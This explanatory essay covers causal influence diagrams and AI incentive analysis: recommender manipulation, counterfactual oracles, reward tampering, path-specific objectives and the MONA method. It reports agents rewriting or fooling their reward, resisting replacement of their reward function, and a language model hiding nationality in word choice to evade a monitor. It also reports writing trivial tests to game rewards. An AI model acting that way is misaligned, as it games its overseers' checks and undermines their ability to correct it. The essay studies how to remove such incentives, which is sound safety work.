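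The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends to developers and users of many more AI systems an existing permission to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. These categories include ethnic origin and health but not gender. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists further conditions. Synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the developer must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected. The permission does not oblige anybody to look for bias, but the Union's AI Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting it, from December 2027 at the earliest.

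These conditions suit a developer who needs to know the ethnic origin of the people in a test set to measure introduced total variation, but not a predictor that takes ethnic origin as an input, because the predictor would need that information about every new applicant for as long as it was in use.

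## When does a system gain by influencing people?

A recommender's choice of posts can change what a user thinks, whereas an insurer's prediction does not change where a driver lives. Carey and colleagues cite a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system trained to get clicks may change its users to make them more predictable. For example, if it is easier to guess what an emotional user will click on, showing posts that stir up strong emotions could get the system more clicks later. To analyse this kind of influence, we have to look at what the decision affects, whereas value of information and response incentives concern what affects the decision.

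### The value of controlling a variable

Decision analysts already had a concept that seems to fit. Shachter defined the value of control in 1986 as what a decision-maker would gain from being able to set a variable. We let the system choose the function of a variable X as well as its own policy, and compare the results:

value of control of X = best expected utility if the system also chooses X's function − best expected utility if it does not

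In symbols, with π for the policy and g for the new function, this is

max over π and g of E_π[U_g] − max over π of E_π[U]

The new function is a soft intervention, so it can use only the inputs X already has. The difference is never negative, because the system can always keep the original function. The 2019 paper called a positive difference an "intervention incentive".

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. Controlling X can help the system in two ways. X may affect utility without going through the decision, or it may affect an observation, so that control over X gives the system better information. The test uses the minimal reduction because the system gains nothing by controlling an observation it can ignore. In the grade predictor, the only directed path from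 gender to accuracy starts with a non-requisite link, so gender has no value of control. Quality of education can have positive value of control, because a predictor that controlled it could give every student the same education, which might make their grades easier to predict.

The grade predictor has no such power, since its predictions do not affect the education applicants have already had. Carey and colleagues make the same objection with a chess program. The program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it has no way to do so. In the content recommender, every variable other than the decision admits positive value of control, including the opinions users held before they saw any posts. To know what the system will try to influence, a designer needs a concept that accounts for what its decisions can change.

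### Influence as a means to utility

Carey and colleagues introduced such a concept in 2020, and Everitt and colleagues later renamed it the instrumental control incentive. The definition compares the outcome of an optimal policy's decision with a hypothetical case. In that case, the decision and all its other effects stay the same, but X takes the value it would have had under a different decision. If expected utility changes, the decision affects utility through X. X has an instrumental control incentive if this happens under every optimal policy.

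Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, given observations o, if for every optimal policy π* there is an alternative decision d such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o]

Here X_d is the value that X would take if the decision were d, and U_{X_d} is the nested counterfactual just described. Judea Pearl called the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that passes through an intermediate variable.

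Suppose again that a recommender shows either political or apolitical posts, this time with different made-up numbers. Apolitical posts don't change the user's opinion and get 0.5 clicks on average. Political posts would get 0.4 clicks if the user's opinion stayed the same, but they polarise the user, which adds 0.3. The best policy is therefore to show political posts, which get 0.7 clicks. If the recommender showed political posts but the user had the opinion that apolitical posts would have left them with, it would get only 0.4 clicks, so opinion has an instrumental control incentive.

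We can also split the 0.2 extra clicks that political posts get over apolitical ones into two effects. The direct effect is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, because this user initially prefers to click on apolitical posts. The effect through opinion is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so political posts get more clicks overall only because they change the user's opinion.

Value of control gives a different result here. Suppose polarised users still give apolitical posts 0.5 clicks. If the recommender could set the user's opinion directly, its best option would be to polarise the user and show political posts, which gets the same 0.7 clicks as before. The value of control is 0 because it measures what further control would add, and the recommender's posts already move the user's opinion to the one that yields the most clicks. Value of control usually overstates a system's reasons to influence something, but in a particular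 model it can also miss one.

The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is simple. A diagram admits one on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X would have been the same under any other decision. If none leads from X to utility, changing X does not change utility. In either case the two sides of the formula are equal. To prove completeness, suppose a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let every later variable on the path copy the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but if X took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would be 0.

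In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path, because the posts come too late to affect the original opinions or the system's model of them.

Whether later opinions lie on the path depends on the objective's time horizon. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender cannot make a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift the user gradually. They observed that platforms such as YouTube seemed to be considering longer-term measures of engagement, partly because these were supposed to reduce clickbait. A longer-term objective might reduce clickbait, but it also counts clicks that depend on how earlier posts have changed the user.

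### Side effects

A recommender can also polarise users without gaining anything from it. Suppose political posts would earn 0.7 clicks whatever the user's opinion. The best policy still shows these posts, and they still polarise the user, but they would earn just as many clicks without doing so. Polarisation is then a side effect, and the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Carey mentions a realistic version in which the persuasive videos are the ones users would have clicked on before their preferences changed.

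Carey's thesis introduces impact incentives to cover such cases. We choose a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. A variable has an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, its expected distance from the value it would have had under the baseline exceeds the threshold. The influence doesn't have to be useful.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the decision has directed paths to both that variable and a utility node. The two paths can be entirely separate. The path to utility is necessary because if the decision could not affect utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline. (Carey's written definition restricts the concept to variables that are not descendants of the decision, which appears to be a slip, since the decision could not affect them.)

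The table shows four recommenders. In each, apolitical posts get 0.5 clicks, political posts get 0.7 and polarise the user, and the baseline is to show apolitical posts.

| Clicks on political posts if opinion stayed the same | Clicks added by polarisation | Instrumental control incentive on opinion? | Impact incentive on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | Yes | Yes |
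| 0.7 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

All four recommenders show the same posts, get the same clicks and leave users equally polarised. An auditor with only those records could not tell which of them gains from polarisation, because that depends on how many clicks political posts would get from users whose opinions had not changed.

In the last row, polarisation reduces this recommender's clicks by 0.2, perhaps because polarised users get angry and close the app. The recommender would get more clicks if it could show political posts without polarising anybody. Oddly, opinion still has an instrumental control incentive, because the formula requires only that the two sides differ. An instrumental control incentive therefore shows that the influence affects the system's utility, but we have to check the sign of the difference to see whether the system gains from it.

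The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were a rival platform that also shows political posts, users would be just as polarised under it, and none of the four recommenders would have an impact incentive.

### One system, two diagrams

Carey also shows that an instrumental control incentive can depend on how we draw the diagram. The example, which the thesis credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, uses Q-learning. In this method, a system learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

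We can model the whole system as one agent that acts to maximise reward. Its action changes the environment, and the environment affects its reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the environment. We can also model only the last step as the agent, where the system picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The agent's utility is then that estimate, which depends on the current situation and the action but not on what happens afterwards. The diagram no longer admits the incentive, and the effect on the environment is a side effect, although the system behaves the same way under both models.

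A diagram of our recommender could miss its incentive in the same way. Suppose the recommender has learned from past data that political posts earn 0.7 clicks and apolitical posts 0.5, and it shows the type with the higher figure. A diagram with the learned figure as its utility has no path through opinion. But the 0.7 includes 0.3 clicks that come from polarising users, so the recommender still chooses political posts for the clicks it gains by influencing opinion. An auditor should therefore find out how a system arrived at the numbers it maximises before accepting that an incentive is absent.

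The choice of nodes raises a similar difficulty. Carroll and colleagues note that it can be hard to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, and that an AI system may not represent the world in these terms. If one node stands for everything in the user's head, an incentive on that node could mean either that the system gains by informing the user or that it gains by changing what the user likes.

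### Does the system intend the influence?

Most people would judge a recommender that polarises users to get clicks more harshly than one that polarises them by accident. If the recommenders were people, we would say that only the first intended to polarise users. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention for influence diagrams without assuming that AI systems have humanlike minds. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

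In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would not have started the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knew that he would destroy the car but did not intend to, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

The definition also covers means to an end. If a robot must stop people from switching it off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to stop them, because it could skip that step if its power were guaranteed. An action can also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Somebody might give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce their tax bill, but would keep the money if they expected only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed,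 would together make another action just as good.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, but in a particular model one can be present without the other. Intention depends on what the agent believes, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on the actual environment. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Assessing intention therefore requires a model of the agent's beliefs.

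An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had a fault similar to that of value of control. Suppose the best outcome for a video recommender is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, but the recommender cannot cause this. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Under the new definition, an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that it believes it can influence.

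However, the new definition fails for the first recommender in the table, which shows political posts only because they polarise people. Suppose apolitical posts were guaranteed to polarise the user too. If polarised users still give apolitical posts 0.5 clicks, political posts remain better at 0.7, so the definition does not count polarisation as intended. The guarantee makes no difference because polarisation increases clicks only on political posts.

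Carey's thesis, which appeared a few months later, proposes a second test that does catch it. Instead of adding the influence to the alternative, we take it away from the policy the system follows:

- *Additive intent*, which is equivalent to the definition of Ward and colleagues, is present if the alternative would do at least as well as the actual policy, given the opinion that the actual policy produces. Here that means 0.5 ≥ 0.7, which is false.
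- *Subtractive intent* is present if the actual policy would do no better than the alternative, given the opinion that the alternative produces. Here that means 0.4 ≤ 0.5, which is true.

If polarised users instead clicked more on everything, and gave apolitical posts 0.8 clicks, polarisation would count as intended on both tests.

Subtractive intent is also stricter than an instrumental control incentive. In the second row of the table, political posts would earn 0.6 clicks without polarisation, still more than apolitical posts would. Polarisation adds clicks, but the recommender would have made the same choice if it could not influence opinion. The same is true in the last two rows. Only the first recommender has subtractive intent, which fits the everyday idea that an intended effect is one of the reasons for a choice.

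All this assumes that we know what the agent believes. We usually can't inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a test based on behaviour alone. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition if the system would respond optimally to every possible intervention and changes its policy only for a strictly higher utility. Few trained systems are likely to meet these conditions exactly, so in practice the test gives evidence of intention rather than proof.

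### When is influence manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They treat an instrumental control incentive as a way to make the idea of incentives precise, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with too little data or training may fail to act on the incentive, and a system with random settings could manipulate somebody by chance, though the probability is very low.

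Imitation is a more realistic way for manipulation to arise without such an incentive. Novels and internet posts contain plenty of manipulation, and a language model trained to predict text can learn to reproduce it. Its training objective compares each predicted word with the real one, so no path to utility runs through a reader's opinions, but the model could still manipulate readers once it is in use. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we have to examine the whole training set-up, including the data, not only the objective. They still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of learned manipulative behaviour.

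Some researchers cautiously treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that, on this view, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would be manipulative. Such a system has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it did not act on it. Students can also agree to the influence, as people do when they ask a recommender to get them to study more. The objection seems decisive against treating every instrumental control incentive as a fault. The graphical test still helps designers find the variables for which they should check what kind of influence benefits the system.

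Covertness helps to separate manipulation from other influence. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but do not agree. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept that more covert influence will usually be more manipulative, but they give guilt trips as a counterexample, since the victim may see perfectly well what the other person is doing. The definition of an instrumental control incentive does not depend on whether the user is aware of the influence, so someone has to investigate that separately.

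To assess harm, we need a comparison, which raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for an impact incentive. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean for a recommender to be absent. Users might see random posts, posts in reverse chronological order or a competitor's recommendations, or they might use no platform at all. We could reach a different verdict on the same recommender with each comparison. The natural course of events can also be harmful, since users might have become more polarised without any recommender.

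Applying the law may not require knowing what the system itself intends. Franklin and colleagues connect intent with the word "purposefully" in the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, and use it to exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could instead attribute an intention to an AI system based on what its designers or users intend, what the product is for, or what effects are foreseeable. If foreseeable effects are enough, a court could treat all four recommenders in the table alike, including the one that loses clicks by polarising its users.

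## Can the objective be changed to remove the incentive?

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. Designers can therefore remove the incentive by cutting the path on either side of the variable. Carey and colleagues point out that, for the recommender, this means stopping posts from changing opinions or stopping changed opinions from affecting utility. People react to what they read, so no one can do much to stop posts from changing opinions. But designers choose the objective, so they can stop changed opinions from affecting utility. Changing the objective in this way cuts a path out of the decision, unlike withholding the high school from the grade predictor, which cut a path into it.

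### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The predicted clicks depend on the posts and on the user's original opinions. Posts still influence opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to utility. The recommender still has reason to choose posts that suit the user, because the posts affect the predicted clicks.

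In our earlier example, apolitical posts got 0.5 clicks, while political posts got 0.4 plus another 0.3 from polarising the user. A model of the original user predicts 0.5 clicks for apolitical posts and 0.4 for political ones, so the recommender switches to apolitical posts. Real clicks fall from 0.7 to 0.5, a loss of almost 30%.

The hard part is finding out what the original user would click on. If the model learns from people who have already read a lot of political posts, it will predict 0.7 clicks for such posts, and the recommender will go back to showing them. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it individually. Carey and colleagues suggest learning from data in which each user sees only one post. Such data take some effort to collect, and they go out of date. Somebody who takes up gardening would keep getting posts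 chosen for their old interests. The platform could refit the model every month, but then this month's posts would affect next month's predictions by changing the user's opinions, and a recommender that optimised over several months would again have an incentive to change them.

A proxy for opinion can bring the old behaviour back. Suppose the platform rewards comments as well as predicted clicks. Political posts make readers angry, and angry readers write more comments, which add the equivalent of 0.2 clicks to each political post's score. Political posts now score 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, against 0.5 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows political posts again and its users end up as polarised as before. Yet the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the path to utility runs through anger instead.

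The redesign can also fail without any proxy. Suppose political posts would get 0.6 clicks from a user whose opinions stayed the same, and polarisation adds only 0.1. The model predicts 0.6 for political posts and 0.5 for apolitical ones, so the redesigned recommender still shows political posts and polarises the user as a side effect, even though it has no incentive to change anybody's opinions.

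### An oracle that ignores its own influence

An AI system that only answers questions, often called an oracle, can still influence the world because people act on its answers. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy. The prediction may cause investors to lose confidence, and the company may then go bankrupt. If the designers reward the system for correct answers, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system can gain from self-fulfilling prophecies.

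Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt if nobody hears a prediction or if the system predicts survival, and a 95% chance if the system predicts bankruptcy. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Predicting survival scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while predicting bankruptcy scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The best policy is therefore to predict bankruptcy, which will probably cause it.

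Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it. Everitt and colleagues describe how this works:

1. Somebody submits a question, and the system produces an answer.
2. A biased coin determines what happens to the answer.
3. On heads, people read the answer, and the system's reward is 0 whether or not the answer is correct.
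4. On tails, nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine compares it with the answer and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

If the coin lands heads, the state of the world does not affect the reward, and if it lands tails, the answer does not affect the state of the world. Either outcome breaks the path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

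In our example, the company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt when nobody reads the answer. Predicting survival then earns 0.8 on average, and predicting bankruptcy earns −0.8. If tails comes up one time in ten, these figures shrink to 0.08 and −0.08, but predicting survival is still the best policy. The system must not know how the coin landed when it answers, because every answer earns the same on heads.

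Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each outcome of the coin. This is necessary because a graph cannot show that two arrows are never active at the same time. A single diagram covering both outcomes would have an arrow from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward, because each effect sometimes occurs. By the graphical test, that diagram would admit an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, although this oracle has none.

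The design wastes some answers, because nobody may read the ones that earn a reward. Making tails rarer wastes fewer answers but gives the system less feedback to learn from. The questions must also have answers that somebody can check later, and the unread answers must stay unread, because the path opens again if, for example, an employee leaks them to investors.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its best answer. People can then read every real answer, but somebody has to build a planning world that correctly represents what happens when nobody reads an answer.

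A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so its answers may be wrong once people act on them. This may be a nuisance for a trader who wants next week's share price. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when we ask about future risks, we want people to act on the warning and prevent what it forecasts.

The oracle can still do harm by accident. If the company has a 60% chance of going bankrupt when nobody hears a prediction, the oracle's best answer is "bankrupt". Once investors read it, the chance rises to 95%, even though the oracle gains nothing from this effect.

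Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information. This restricts the system's influence rather than changing its objective. They intend both designs to prevent an oracle from manipulating its users into releasing it, and a short answer leaves little room for that. But a short answer could still be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the single word "bankrupt" is enough to ruin our company.

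### When the reward itself is open to influence

A system may gain by influencing its own reward. In their 2019 paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues mention that a player can make the *Super Mario* game environment run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons. In principle, a system that plays the game for points could use this to rewrite its score without finishing the game.

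In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms of tampering. A system can tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a score. It can also tamper with the function's input, so that the rule is unchanged but receives false information.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point per room and can clean five rooms an hour, so it can earn 10 points in two hours. It could instead spend the first hour rewriting its reward function so that the second hour gives 100 points, however dirty the rooms are. If the robot maximises whatever its reward function awards at the time, rewriting the function is the better plan.

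Evaluating every plan with the current reward function removes the incentive to rewrite it. The current function gives 1 point per room, so cleaning for two hours is worth 10 points, while rewriting the function and then cleaning for an hour is worth at most 5. The robot can still change its future reward function, but the change no longer affects the utility it maximises. The score falls from 100 to 10, but the designers lose nothing they wanted, because the other 90 points did not represent any cleaning.

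Using the current reward function can give the robot an incentive to stop its designers from replacing that function. Suppose they plan to replace it after an hour, so that the robot does laundry instead. If the robot foresees that this will mean five fewer clean rooms, its current function will favour preventing the change. The path now runs from the robot's decision through the later function and the robot's later actions to the number of clean rooms. The designers can close this path by making the robot plan as if it would follow its current function throughout. The robot then has no incentive to prevent the change, but it also won't prepare for the laundry.

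Freezing the function does not help against false input. If the robot sticks a photograph of a tidy room over its camera, the current function will give the picture the highest score. To remove this incentive, the designers have to reward the actual state of the rooms rather than the camera image. The robot then has to estimate that state by a method it could not benefit from corrupting. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give separate design principles for the two forms of tampering and argue that the principles together can keep both from becoming instrumental goals.

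### Path-specific objectives

Using predicted clicks or the current reward function means evaluating a decision as if one variable had stayed as it was. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, because ranking beliefs from better to worse may be unethical, and designers might get the ranking wrong. A market price can also be delicate, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

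Farquhar and colleagues train the system on the effect of its action that does not pass through the delicate variables. For an action a, a default action ā and delicate variables Z, the objective is, apart from a constant,

U_{π, a, Z_ā}(ε)

Here π is the policy we assume for later actions, ε is the noise variables, and Z_ā is the value the delicate variables would have taken under the default action. The objective is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, but the system now maximises it, whereas the definition uses it to detect an effect through a variable. Since Z_ā does not depend on a, the system cannot gain from changing the delicate variables.

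For our recommender, let opinion be the delicate variable and apolitical posts the default. Political posts score 0.4, the clicks they would get from a user whose opinions were those that result from seeing apolitical posts. Apolitical posts score 0.5, so the recommender shows those. But if the designers take the platform's existing practice as the default, and the platform already shows political posts, Z_ā is a polarised opinion. Political posts then score 0.7 and, if polarised users still give apolitical posts 0.5 clicks, the recommender shows political posts and continues to polarise people. It has no instrumental control incentive on opinion in either case, so the choice of default matters as much as removing the incentive.

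There are three ways to estimate the value of the delicate variables:

- *Policy baseline.* The designers choose a policy they trust and simulate what would have happened to the delicate variables under it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled approach, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- *State baseline.* The designers use a rule for how the variables tend to change on their own, which requires knowing how they normally develop.
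- *Fixed state.* The designers record the variables at the start and treat them as constant. This is the simplest approach, and it works if the variables would have changed little.

Rewarding predicted clicks and using the current reward function are both fixed-state methods. Decoupled approval, another earlier proposal, uses a policy baseline. It gives the system feedback on a different action from the one it took, so the system cannot use an action to tamper with that action's evaluation.

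No experiment can measure the path-specific effect beyond a single time step. Designers can calculate it in a simulator, where they control every variable, but outside a simulator they need further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it does not depend on the system's action. Such an estimate may still be a poor guide to the best action.

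### Ice cream and drifting preferences

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into a river.

The person's position is the delicate variable, and the objective treats it as fixed. Under this objective, the short way earns nothing while the person is on the path, so the agent goes the long way. The table shows the average rewards with and without an 11-point penalty for barging. Neither objective includes this penalty, which represents what the designers care about but have not managed to specify.

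| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, since the path is clear. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, because the agent responds to changes in the delicate variable without having a reason to cause them. (No reward in the example is available for pulling the person out of the river.)

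Their second experiment uses an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users visit more often after clicking on an article, and they become more interested in the topics they see. A population of small neural networks learns to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that have attracted predictable users and made those users' tastes even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they see nothing wrong with winning loyal users through good service.

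They changed the score used for selection so that it ignored the recommender's effect on preferences, and ran each version 100 times. All three ways of estimating the delicate variables slowed the drift in preferences, with the policy baseline doing slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty did not change appreciably, and training time rose by less than 15%. On this evidence, removing the incentive can have few drawbacks. But the simulation already contained the causal graph and every user's preferences, which a real platform would have to find out.

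The path-specific objective removed the incentive to change users' preferences, but the preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because users in this simulation grow fonder of anything they see. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics more often.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens if somebody presses the right spots but not if they fumble at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. However, they also note that the content that best fits a user's current views might happen to radicalise them. One such case is enough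 to show that a variable is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable.

Designers cannot infer stability from the path they have removed, because stability depends on what the system does for other reasons. They also need to draw the right graph, observe the delicate variables well enough to model them, and decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

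### Replacing later rewards with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with systems that could set up a problem in one step and profit from it in a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to high total reward. An action at step i counts for

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

where the r terms are the expected rewards at each step, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later rewards less weight. Under myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, the action counts only for

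r_i^I + r_i^A

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's consequences. The system can still learn long-term plans, but only because the overseer approves of their steps in advance.

The paper uses influence diagrams to prove one theorem, in a few lines, by applying the path test from *Agent Incentives* to diagrams of ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths run from an action through all later states to all later rewards, so the diagram admits instrumental control incentives on all of these states and rewards. Under MONA, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for that action, so the diagram admits these incentives only on the immediate reward, the approval and the state that the action directly produces. The theorem does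 not show whether trained systems behave accordingly, which the paper tests with experiments. The MONA diagram also shows that the system may still gain by deceiving the overseer who approves its actions.

In one of the experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviews synthetic loan applications in two steps. It first summarises the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, which is a sensitive attribute. It then accepts or rejects the applicant based on the summary alone. A second model penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The decision earns a reward if it matches a label in the data.

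Farquhar and colleagues deliberately biased these labels, marking every Welsh applicant for acceptance and every English applicant for rejection. Apart from nationality, the only useful information in the application is whether the applicant's income exceeds their expenses, which predicts the label correctly just 70% of the time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore match at most 70% of the labels, while one that uses it can match them all.

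With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it was almost never penalised for mentioning it. It had learned to hide the information in its choice of words. In one case, it summarised two applications that were identical except that one was from a Welsh teacher and the other from an English one. Both teachers had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but the summary for the English teacher described these finances more doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions.

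With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. Training no longer rewarded the model for writing summaries that helped the later decision, which removed the incentive to hide information in them. Agreement with the labels was up to 30 percentage points lower, but this matters only if the labels can be trusted. The designers could have deleted the nationality beforehand in this task, but the task represents cases where that is impossible because a system needs the information for one step and should not pass it on to the next.

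MONA does not remove every incentive to discriminate. The decision step is still rewarded for matching the biased labels, so if a summary revealed nationality for some other reason, training would still favour using that information, just as a lender gains from using a proxy left in the data.

A further experiment shows that the incentive can easily return. The researchers gave the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and calculated the approval from the resulting decision, instead of judging the summary in advance. This creates a new path from the summary through the fixed copy's decision to the approval, although it seems a sensible way to measure whether a summary is useful. The model soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary again. Approval by a prediction market could fail similarly, since traders who noticed the hidden signal would forecast a high score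 without mentioning why.

The other two experiments concern tampering with an evaluation. In one, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program, which earns a reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, so the redesign sacrificed nothing that the designers wanted.

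In the other, an agent in a small grid world is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box going in. An agent that plans far ahead can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for double the reward. MONA prevented this. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised and how accurate the approval was. The agent was more likely to block the camera when it optimised further ahead, but when the approval was inaccurate, it had to optimise further ahead to do the task well. A poor overseer therefore makes it harder to have both safety and performance.

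In theory, MONA with perfect approval produces the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer cannot approve of a plan whose merit nobody can see. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. They advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025, partly for this reason and partly because people could still detect and correct most bad behaviour.

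The designers also have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that checks for the expected tests and prints the expected answers. It also doesn't guarantee that a system will never exploit several steps together. An action approved for good reasons may happen to make later cheating easy, and the system can then use an opportunity it had no incentive to create. Farquhar and colleagues expect these accidents to be much less dangerous than a system that searches for such opportunities, but they have no proof that the accidents will be rare.

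## What changes with several decisions or several agents?

In the MONA experiments, the loan reviewer's final decision had no information link from nationality, but under ordinary reinforcement learning, the summary it had written earlier revealed the applicant's nationality. A single-decision test of the final step treats the summaries as fixed, so it cannot detect the system's incentive to include nationality in them.

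### Paying for information

In a system with several decisions, an early decision can provide information for a later one. University 2, which secretly wants more men, sees only each applicant's department and would gain 0.2 per applicant from knowing gender. Suppose it can add a question to the application form that reveals gender but lowers its utility by c per applicant. Its expected utility per applicant is 0.3 without the question and 0.5 − c with it, so it will ask whenever c is less than 0.2, which is the value of the information.

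University 1, which only wants the right number of students in each department, would pay nothing for the question. The two universities had identical admissions records, but an auditor could tell them apart by seeing which one pays. This works only if department does not perfectly predict gender, since otherwise University 2 would not pay either.

The path from the question to utility runs through the university's own later decision:

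question → answer → admission → utility

An incentive to influence the answer therefore depends on whether knowing it would improve the admission decision. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a general version of this condition. A system can intentionally influence a variable to achieve an outcome only if, wherever the path to that outcome passes through a later decision, that decision would be worse without the observation that precedes it on the path. Only University 2 meets this condition.

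We can analyse a diagram with several decisions by reducing it to a single decision. Everitt and colleagues mention that fixing the policies for the later decisions turns them into ordinary chance nodes. The single-decision theorems then apply to the decision that remains.

The result depends on which policies we hold fixed. If University 2 will admit only men once it knows everybody's gender, asking is worth up to 0.2. If it will keep admitting everyone to A and no one to B whatever the answers, asking is worth nothing. The university loses no utility under the second policy as long as it never asks, so we could easily choose that policy by mistake. To avoid this, we must work out the best later policy for every situation that might arise.

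### Why the single-decision proof fails

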